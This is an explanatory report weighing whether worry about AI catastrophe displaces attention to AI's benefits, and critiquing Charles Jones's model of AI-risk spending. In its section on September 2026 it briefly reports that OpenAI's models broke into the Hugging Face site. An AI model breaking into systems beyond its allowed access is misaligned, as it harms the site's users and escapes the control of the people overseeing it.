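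People can adopt AI quickly and still use it poorly. In a 2025 survey of researchers around the world, 58 percent used AI tools in their work, up from 37 percent a year earlier, but only 27 percent thought they had adequate training. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* attributes some of the rush to career incentives that reward speed and volume, and calls for a more deliberate approach. Among American workers, time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. Some of the less educated, lower-paid or junior workers may have jobs in which AI is little use, but others may lack the training or permission to use it.

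Markets will probably deliver the gains that the buyer of an AI tool can keep, such as faster customer support. They are less reliable when the benefit goes to other people. An employer that teaches its staff to work well with AI may lose them to a competitor. A vendor whose diagnostic software already sells has little reason to pay for a trial that might show no benefit to patients. The Swedish screening trial relied largely on public and charitable money, and its results are useful to every health service. The same problem affects laboratories that can test the growing backlog of hypotheses, because much of a discovery's value goes to people who didn't pay for it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

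The premise is therefore partly right, but it supports specific spending more than a general call for attention. A research council can fund clinical trials and laboratory capacity without most people hearing about it, even while newspapers are full of stories about extinction. Changing how labour and software are taxed is different, because a legislature is unlikely to do it unless voters care.

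## Checking whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to benefits

To support the distraction hypothesis, someone has to show that the benefits of AI get less attention than they would if people weren't worried about catastrophe. Showing that benefits get little attention, or that catastrophe gets a lot, is not enough. A legislature may leave its taxes alone, or a health service may decline to pay for a trial, for many reasons other than preoccupation with catastrophe.

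The share of AI coverage devoted to benefits can fall even when the amount doesn't. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about AI in a month, 30 of them on its benefits. After a frightening resignation, it runs 150, still with 30 on benefits. The share has fallen from 30 to 20 percent, but readers have lost no coverage of benefits. If the paper had instead kept to 100 articles and cut those on benefits to 20, worry about catastrophe would have displaced ten of them. Mollick's complaint about stolen attention could describe either case.

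### Public concern

If attention to extinction displaced other concerns among the public, people who hear about extinction would care less about AI's other effects than similar people who don't. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning what people hear. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterwards.

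Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In Study 3, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

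| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
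| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 three or four would pass by luck alone.

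The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, so participants had evidently absorbed them. If that fear distracted people from immediate harms, the headlines would have lowered ratings of those harms. The only fall was 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the threshold. Study 3 found a small rise, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which allows for a fall of about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Study 3 also deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, while participants in Study 2 rated only one statement of each kind. Some distraction is therefore still possible, but it would have to be slight.

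This is a good answer to people who say that talk of doom hides present harms, but a weaker one to Mollick. Participants in every group rated benefits, and in Study 3 they thought AI more capable of producing benefits than existential harm, and more likely to do so. But the article's text reports no test of whether the extinction headlines lowered the ratings of benefits. Anyone citing the study on this point would need to find such a test in the appendix or run one on the data, which Hoes and Gilardi have made public. Comparing the extinction group with the control group would show whether fear makes people expect less good from AI. Comparing it with the group that read about benefits would show what readers miss when an article on extinction replaces one on medicine.

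Ratings are also a rough substitute for attention. A person can still believe that AI tutors would do a great deal of good but never think about them because everyone is discussing something else. Reading five headlines once can't reproduce the effect of a month of alarming news, which might be larger or might wear off.

Arvind Narayanan, one of three writers who denied in 2023 that extinction was an urgent priority, praised the study when it appeared and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and distracting the groups that lobby governments, and he doesn't think either has happened.

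If extinction were crowding out other subjects, we would also expect people to find it compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand action on AI risk. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to see which might get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

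Trippenbach and colleagues' method cannot establish their conclusion that extinction fails to mobilise the public. Asking people to pick the best and worst of four messages only ranks the messages against one another, and the lowest of the six themes might still move many people. Someone can also find a story gripping without writing to a politician about it. All six themes were dangers, so the test could not show whether people would rather hear about extinction or about a benefit such as better cancer detection.

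Google searches measure attention more directly than ratings or petitions do. In late 2023, a researcher in AI governance, whose work was closer to the safety camp than to its critics, compared searches from before and after that spring's warnings about extinction. Searches had risen for algorithmic bias, AI ethics, and four of the five prominent AI ethics advocates in the sample. The researcher then estimated how interest in extinction affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of them, the estimate was consistent with no effect. Interest in extinction seemed to reduce searches about copyright and AI ethics, and to increase searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

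The estimates rest on the unlikely assumption that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and the researcher called the estimates weak evidence. They also cover only harms and the people who campaign against them. Researchers could easily repeat the exercise with searches for AI tutors or AI diagnosis, using September 2026 as the period of alarm.

Fear of AI doesn't seem to stop people using it. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, who would number about 20 million across those countries. These people use AI avidly and are more likely than average to trust it to manage their money or mentor their children, but they are also acutely worried about its risks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and Lazer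 and colleagues found that 45 percent of American workers use AI for their jobs at least monthly. If workers are as concerned as everyone else, at least 18 percent of them are both concerned and regular users, because the two percentages add up to 18 more than 100. People can therefore fear AI and still use it, though fear might make them use it less than they otherwise would.

### Money and talent

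Worry about catastrophe would displace money if a grant for research on runaway AI would otherwise have paid for, say, a trial of tutoring software. People usually argue about this by comparing totals. According to Stanford University's AI Index, corporate investment in AI worldwide was $252 billion in 2024. Charitable funding for AI safety that year was very roughly $100 million, so the ratio was about 2,500 to 1. AI companies also pay for their own safety research but don't publish comparable totals. If their spending made the safety figure ten times as large, the ratio would still be about 250 to 1. Both sums have probably grown a lot since.

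The ratio does rule out one version of the complaint, that safety work has held AI back by taking its money. If donors had put all those charitable dollars into building and selling AI instead, investment would have risen by 0.04 percent.

But corporate investment is the wrong thing to compare with safety spending. Most of it pays for building AI and buying AI companies, and some of the products will replace people instead of helping them. Little of it pays for work that markets tend to underfund, such as independent trials in hospitals or training for teachers. Public and charitable spending on that kind of work would be a much better comparison, but the usual statistics don't report it separately. If it were $200 million a year, moving the safety money there would increase it by half. A lopsided ratio also doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good, since a small field can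 have more money than good projects.

The effect also depends on what a particular donor would otherwise fund. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest charitable funder of AI safety, also funds global health work. If it cut its safety grants, the money might go to preventing malaria rather than to improving AI tools such as tutoring software. The opportunity cost of worrying about catastrophe would then fall on people at risk of malaria.

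Grant records give a more direct test, though again only of attention to harms. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount rose almost fourfold. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take many months to change course, so these grants don't rule out a slower effect. But they show that the people who complained most about distraction were not losing their funding at the time.

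The number of people working full-time on AI safety is also small. Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 in 2025, some 600 of them in technical research. Many of the technical researchers would otherwise be making AI models more capable, because that work suits their training and pays best. Coxon, for example, spent three years training models before resigning in September 2026. Worry about catastrophe may therefore draw some excellent engineers away from AI companies, but probably very few away from hospitals and schools.

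### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In policy, evidence of distraction would be a useful programme that a government dropped or delayed because ministers and officials were occupied with catastrophe. The best period to check is late 2023, when governments took the danger most seriously. That November, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained this emphasis on catastrophe by saying that other international bodies already handled present harms.

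Outside the summit, governments also paid attention to AI's benefits. Days before it began, Britain announced £100 million to speed up the use of AI against disease. In the same week, President Biden signed an executive order that addressed fraud, bias and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and the White House promised resources for teachers using AI tools such as personalised tutoring. Narayanan cites the order as a case in which campaigners on extinction and on present harms helped each other, though they were unwilling to work together. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but signed another promoting AI education in schools three months later, so support for AI in education didn't depend on a president's concern about catastrophe.

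The summits' agendas soon expanded beyond safety. At Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusion. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *JD Vance Rails Against 'Excessive' AI Regulation in a Rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that European countries and China signed a document supporting responsible AI, but the United States did not. In February 2026 New Delhi held the AI Impact Summit, where safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside science, skills and economic development.

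If alarm about extinction did crowd out the benefits, the effect ended within about 15 months. The summits do support one idea behind the distraction hypothesis, that more time on one subject can leave less for another at a meeting of a few days, but here discussion of opportunity displaced discussion of safety. Politics explains much of the change, because the United States had a new government and India had its own reasons to care about development. The alarm may also have contributed to its own decline. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable.

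Employment, one of the subjects Mollick calls neglected, is where governments' neglect is hardest to blame on fear of catastrophe. In June 2026, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force, according to The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026). By then, governments had been promoting AI's opportunities at the summits for more than a year, so something other than fear of extinction must explain most of the neglect. Disagreement over what to do, or doubt that the job losses will come, would explain it at least as well.

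### What happened in September 2026

Alarm had been building for some months before Coxon resigned. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in early June for AI developers to slow down or suspend their work, and that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said in late July that companies might need to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI also disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

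Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers who see the hazards carry on because they fear a less careful rival will overtake them. Hubinger agreed with Coxon the next day, gave his estimate of the odds, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

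On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay opens with the benefits of AI, which Amodei thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He was nevertheless persuaded that companies should slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a group of badly aimed AI agents would attempt. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Altman quickly committed OpenAI to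 the proposal on outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

Trump called the concerns about AI risks a hoax and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*. Vance described AI companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse" and told Americans not to be scared, as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. But he also asked Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, disagreed with the American government and called for common international standards, as Andersen (2026) reported in *Bygger ni Frankenstein*.

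The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent thought it almost certain. When made to choose between caution and benefits, 48 percent said that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause its development, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

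Someone who calls AI good enough may be happy with the AI they have, so calling it that isn't clear evidence that fear makes people give up benefits. A pause would not prevent most of what Mollick wants, such as better use of AI in schools and offices, because that depends on people learning to use existing models well. It would delay the benefits that depend on better models. That delay is a real drawback of caution, but it isn't distraction, because people would have to wait for cures however much attention they gave them.

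Fear of extinction did not stop people from expecting job losses either. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a survey of about 2,300 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, dated the day after Coxon's resignation. It found that 64 percent thought advanced AI was likely to threaten human survival eventually, while 80 percent expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Franzen notes that critics have accused the firm, which is aligned with the Democrats, of asking leading questions about AI. The percentages may therefore be too high, but that would not obviously explain why more people expected job losses than a threat to survival.

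Work on AI itself continued rapidly. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, despite its chief executive's essay. Microsoft's study of AI diagnosis came out in October, and by late November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). These successes are weak evidence about whether worry reduced attention to benefits, because researchers had begun most of this work before September. A foundation that lost interest in AI tutors that month would have fewer results to show in 2028, not in November.

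People who warn of AI catastrophe still promote AI's benefits. In June, Amodei announced a policy framework for people who lose their jobs to AI, alongside a legislative proposal on testing the most capable models. His essay that month also covered tax and scientific innovation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from the end of November, opens with the treatments that drew him to AI. He still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because of those benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible, to make time to negotiate with China. People who expect disaster disagree about how much benefit to postpone, so they have to think about the benefits.

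Mollick's complaint fits the media best. Franzen wrote that a reader of the September headlines could be forgiven for thinking that AI was about to wipe out humanity. Some commentators used the alarm to raise other subjects. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's essay by asking whether an industry racing for customers and investors should police itself, and Franzen went on to argue that people who misuse AI are a greater danger than AI acting alone. The alarm brought readers to articles about corporate power and misuse that they might not otherwise have opened. But these articles were also about dangers, so they do not answer a complaint about neglected benefits.

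### Where attention is limited

The strongest remaining case for displacement concerns resources that nobody can quickly increase, such as the front page of a newspaper. A television programme with ten minutes for AI has less time for schools if it covers extinction, and the producer will usually choose the more dramatic subject. Websites have more room, but their readers' time is still limited. Counting articles on AI's benefits before and after 8 September would show how much coverage those benefits lost. The count should record the number of articles, their share of all AI coverage, and how many people read them.

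Officials' time is limited in the same way, at least for a few months. Suppose a ministry has 20 people working on AI and moves five of them to frontier safety for three months after a scare. Its other projects lose 15 person-months of work. If those five were preparing guidance on AI in hospitals, the guidance will be late, and surveys of public opinion won't show the delay. But a scare can also lead a finance ministry to pay for more staff. Britain set up a new institute for AI safety in 2023 instead of asking its health service to do the work. Worry about catastrophe is therefore most likely to displace other work right after a scare, before budgets can grow, and in small governments that couldn't hire specialists even with more money.

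Senior researchers and executives are the hardest to replace, as Amodei's career illustrates. He started as a biologist hoping to find treatments for disease, moved into AI in 2014 to speed up that search, and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He published his best-known essay on AI's benefits in 2024, and his essays in 2026 have dealt mainly with risk and policy. He would reply that the benefits depend on controlling the risks. Even so, the time that someone with his knowledge spends on the risks leaves less for planning how hospitals should use the treatments that AI discovers.

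These effects are plausible, but too small to show up in broad trends in opinion, funding or legislation. Someone who believes that worry about catastrophe displaces attention to benefits could make the case better with particular examples, such as a school programme that lost its main supporter in the ministry or a trial whose funder moved to AI safety. They would then need to check that this worry was the reason, since budget cuts and changes of minister end far more education programmes than it does.

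## Working out how much spending a small risk justifies

Worry about AI catastrophe may displace little else today, partly because governments spend so little on preventing one. Some economists recommend spending far more, enough to compete with almost any other public programme. The best-known calculation is by Charles Jones of Stanford, whose 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* concludes that in most scenarios the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of its output every year, or about $300 billion. The first steps are simple arithmetic that a reader can repeat with any probability of catastrophe. The later steps depend on how much the spending reduces the risk, and the paper's figures for those steps are inconsistent.

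### What avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. American agencies derive it mainly from wages. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) quotes an example from the *New York Times*. If logging kills one lumberjack in 1,000 and employers must pay each lumberjack an extra $1,000 a year to accept that risk, then 1,000 lumberjacks receive $1 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $1 million. The figure American agencies actually use is around $10 million.

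Jones applies that figure to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American output per person, which is about $85,000. The amount is so large because death would take all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 for an average American. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of output per person, which Jones rounds to 5 percent.

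Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its output as people stayed home and businesses closed in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones suggests that if Americans gave up that much over a 0.3 percent risk, they might reasonably spend a similar amount on a larger one.

The comparison shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when many lives are in danger, but it is less useful for setting a budget. About 1.3 million Americans died of Covid-19 anyway, so losing 4 percent of output did not eliminate a 0.3 percent risk. Judging whether the loss was worthwhile would require knowing how many more people would have died without it, and Jones does not claim it was the right amount. The loss was also brief. Spending 1 percent of output a year for a decade would cost each person about $8,500, compared with $3,400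 for a single year at 4 percent.

Other economists had already used the value of a statistical life in this way. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimated that people would give up 10 percent or more of their annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. They also found that the amount people would pay to avoid one catastrophe depends on which others they face. A government therefore can't calculate a separate budget for each danger and add up the budgets.

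### From willingness to pay to a budget

The $100,000 is the value of eliminating the whole risk. A programme that lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would be worth $10,000 per person, and one that had no effect would be worth nothing. Jones therefore built a model to find the budget at which another dollar of safety spending is worth exactly what people give up to pay for it. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much risk people should accept for faster growth, but this model takes the development of AI as given.

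The model has one dangerous period, after which humanity either dies out or is safe from AI. People choose their spending on safety, x, to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here y is their income and u(y − x) is the satisfaction they get from what they don't spend on safety. The remaining probability of extinction is δ(x), V is the value of their lives after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Jones assumes that when a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to them. This also makes each further cut in consumption more painful than the last, which limits how much they will spend on safety.

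The effect of spending comes from a second function. If n is total spending measured in years of national output, Jones's function is equivalent to

δ = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ

The first term is the part of the risk that spending cannot remove, and the second is the part that shrinks as spending increases.

| Variable | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀, risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
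| φ, share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| ξ, share of the removable risk that one year's output would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

With the baseline values, spending a year's output would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's output would lower it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5 percent. The values for φ and ξ are assumptions, because there are no data to estimate them from.

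Jones then changed one assumption at a time. This report adds the last two columns below, which multiply the paper's results by output per person and by the value of a life, without discounting.

| Scenario | Best spending, share of output each year | Risk that remains | Total cost per person | Value per person of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
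| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's output removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | $173,000 | $38,000 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing every variable at random from its range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In 33 percent it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that a given budget is right.

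None of these results gives any weight to future generations. When Jones added one future generation the same size as the present population, the baseline rose from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

### Why the model's budgets are too large

In every row of the table, people pay more than the safety is worth to them. The paper's explanation of the baseline contains the same contradiction. Jones calculates that people would pay at most 60 percent of one year's output to remove all the risk that money can remove. But the recommended budget is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, or 158 percent of one year's output, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk.

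The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption, with $10 million equal to 180 years, but treats the income of the whole ten-year period as a single unit. This overstates benefits tenfold relative to costs. Correcting it has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten, so the 15.8 percent that Jones gives for a 1 percent risk is really the answer for a 10 percent risk, and the 8.3 percent is the answer for a 5 percent risk.

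With the baseline assumptions and a 1 percent risk, the corrected budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. By a rough recalculation, more than three-quarters of the simulations would also give zero. Adding one future generation raises the corrected baseline budget from zero to nearly 3 percent of output a year, so future generations matter a good deal more than Jones suggests.

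*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result from computer security that gives a separate check. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best budget for protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Spending has diminishing returns, so removing the last part of a risk usually costs more than it is worth. Jones's function for the effect of spending satisfies their assumptions. If half of a 1 percent risk is removable, the expected loss from that half is $50,000 per person. The budget should then not exceed about $18,000 per person, or roughly 2 percent of output a year for ten years, even if safety research is extremely effective.

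The mistake does not affect the first step, in which avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, and it does not mean that present spending is high enough. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said the exact figure was unknown but "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Current charitable spending is so small that he could easily be right even if 1 percent of output is far too much.

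### Where the case for large spending ends

The model is a poor guide to small budgets, because in it the first billion dollars does only slightly more good per dollar than the rest of the first year's output. Real safety work might consist of a few cheap and very useful projects, followed by many expensive ones that achieve little. In that case, the corrected model could put justified spending at zero even though the cheap projects were well worth funding.

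A simpler method is to start with a budget and calculate what the spending would have to achieve. The table does this for three levels of risk, valuing a life at $10 million and counting 340 million Americans. The calculations leave out discounting, which would make every requirement somewhat stricter.

| Risk of extinction | Value per person of removing all of it | The same, as a share of output each year for 20 years | Share of the risk that $10 billion in total must remove | Share that $100 billion a year for ten years must remove | Share that 1% of output a year for ten years must remove |
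|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | 5.9% | 0.03% | 3% | 9% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 29% | 88% |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 0.06% | 3% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the risk is 1 percent, spending 1 percent of output a year is justified if it removes about a tenth of that risk. At 0.1 percent, the same spending would have to remove nearly all of the risk, so there is almost no case for spending that much. At 0.01 percent, even eliminating the risk would not be worth $100 billion a year, the amount that Jones's August 2025 slides call "straightforward to justify". A $10 billion programme could still be worthwhile at that level, but it would have to remove 3 percent of the risk.

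The probability has to cover the same years as the budget. Jones's 1 percent is for the next decade or two. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent by 2100 may think only a small part of it falls in the next ten years. But a safety method developed now might keep protecting people after those ten years.

### What the money would buy

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in July 2025. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* calls the paper "admirably bold" and argues that economists should not abandon an important problem for lack of data. But Lashkari doubts the comparison with Covid-19, because that disease caused identifiable deaths and the costs of responding were well defined, while the danger from AI and the investment needed to reduce it are much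 less clear.

Lashkari also questions whether spending on safety is separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Many proposals for reducing the risk would slow development or change its direction, so their main drawback would be delayed benefits, which don't appear in a safety budget. AI investment was about 1 percent of American output, according to the slides, so Jones's minimum would have matched everything the country was investing in AI at the time.

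Another of Lashkari's slides shows how much depends on the assumed effectiveness. In an early part of the paper, Jones uses a shortcut, in which the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals

effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the formula gives 1.8 percent. Lashkari translates these assumptions into about $1,000 per person, a figure he marks with two question marks, and the full model's baseline into nearly $14,000 a year. In slides for the same meeting, Jones also reached 1.8 percent with a risk of 0.1 percent, by assuming that spending was ten times as effective. If neither the risk nor the effectiveness is known, the formula can produce almost any budget.

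Jones acknowledges the gap, asking in the slides what evidence exists on how effective spending is. In the later set, Jones suggests slowing down, funding safety research or concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, notes that Jones does not say how so much money might be spent, and guesses that it might go to computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties.

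It is better to start with particular measures and their costs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley do this for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They estimate that a list of American measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, near the bottom of the official range, and discount the total heavily because the benefit comes later, but it is still worth $646 billion. Like Jones, they don't rely on future generations, and about 80 percent of the benefit, measured in years of life, goes to Americans alive today.

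More than nine-tenths of the projected cost is for defence against pandemics, including a national system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. The AI part, which would fund safety research and governance work, costs up to $10 billion. By Shulman and Thornley's method, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by about 1 in 65,000. This seems a modest requirement, but they offer no separate estimate of what the AI work would achieve. The figure of 0.1 points for the whole list is their own judgement, and they concede that a full defence of it would need more detail.

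Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled the same uncertainty from an AI company's point of view. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces danger. Its main scenario uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies develop AI at full speed. In this scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the monthly risk in 2.9 months. A regulator could keep that risk below roughly 1 percent a month and delay AI by no more than a year only if safety research were at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Evidence about this productivity is therefore valuable, and a government might fund it before committing to a large programme.

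### One person's death and everyone's

Researchers usually derive the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, such as those of a dangerous job. Someone might give up $1,000 a year to avoid a risk of that size, but at the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk would take $100,000, which many people do not have. Jones's model partly allows for this, because giving up consumption hurts more as people get poorer. The value of a statistical life is still uncertain, though. *The myth of wage compensation* draws on the economist Peter Dorman to argue that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. Researchers can instead use surveys that ask people what they would pay, but respondents do not have to spend the money.

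Lashkari raises a harder question, whether the death of everyone is simply the sum of eight billion deaths, but doesn't answer it. The economist Judith Chevalier, who discussed the chapter version of Jones's paper, found a way to compare this assumption with what governments do. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she calls Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly, seemingly "incontrovertible", but doubts that the value of a statistical life describes what people will pay to prevent extinction.

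Chevalier tests Jones's method on asteroid spending. NASA deflected a harmless asteroid in 2022, and Chevalier guesses that the agency's work has halved the danger from asteroids to the United States, lowering each American's risk of death over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average. The work cost about $3 billion, or roughly $750,000 per life saved. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones's method would justify.

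This may mean that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, that they have trouble thinking about very small probabilities, or that each country hopes another will pay. Chevalier considers all three explanations and doesn't choose between them. A low budget shows what a government was willing to spend, which may not be what it should have spent. NASA may also have found an unusually cheap way to save lives, in which case the low cost per life wouldn't imply that those lives were given a low value.

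Other arguments support a higher value. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, a loss that adding up individual deaths leaves out. Shulman and Thornley add that some official guidance recommends putting a higher value on preventing a death from cancer than an accidental death, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they think the same could apply to an engineered plague. They also partly address the problem of countries leaving the cost to others. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points is too expensive for the United States by their cautious method, but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

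### Where the next dollar does most good

Even a correct calculation of this kind would show only whether a safety budget is worth more than it costs. Someone dividing money between safety and collaboration also needs to know how much good the next dollar would do in each.

Jones's function illustrates the difference. Suppose the initial risk is 10 percent and the other assumptions stay at their baseline values. The first year's worth of output spent on safety costs $85,000 per person and removes risk worth $250,000. The second costs the same and removes risk worth $125,000, and the third removes risk worth only $62,500. Together, the three cost $255,000 and bring benefits of $437,500, so the whole programme looks worthwhile. But the third costs more than the benefit it brings, so people would be better off spending that money on something else.

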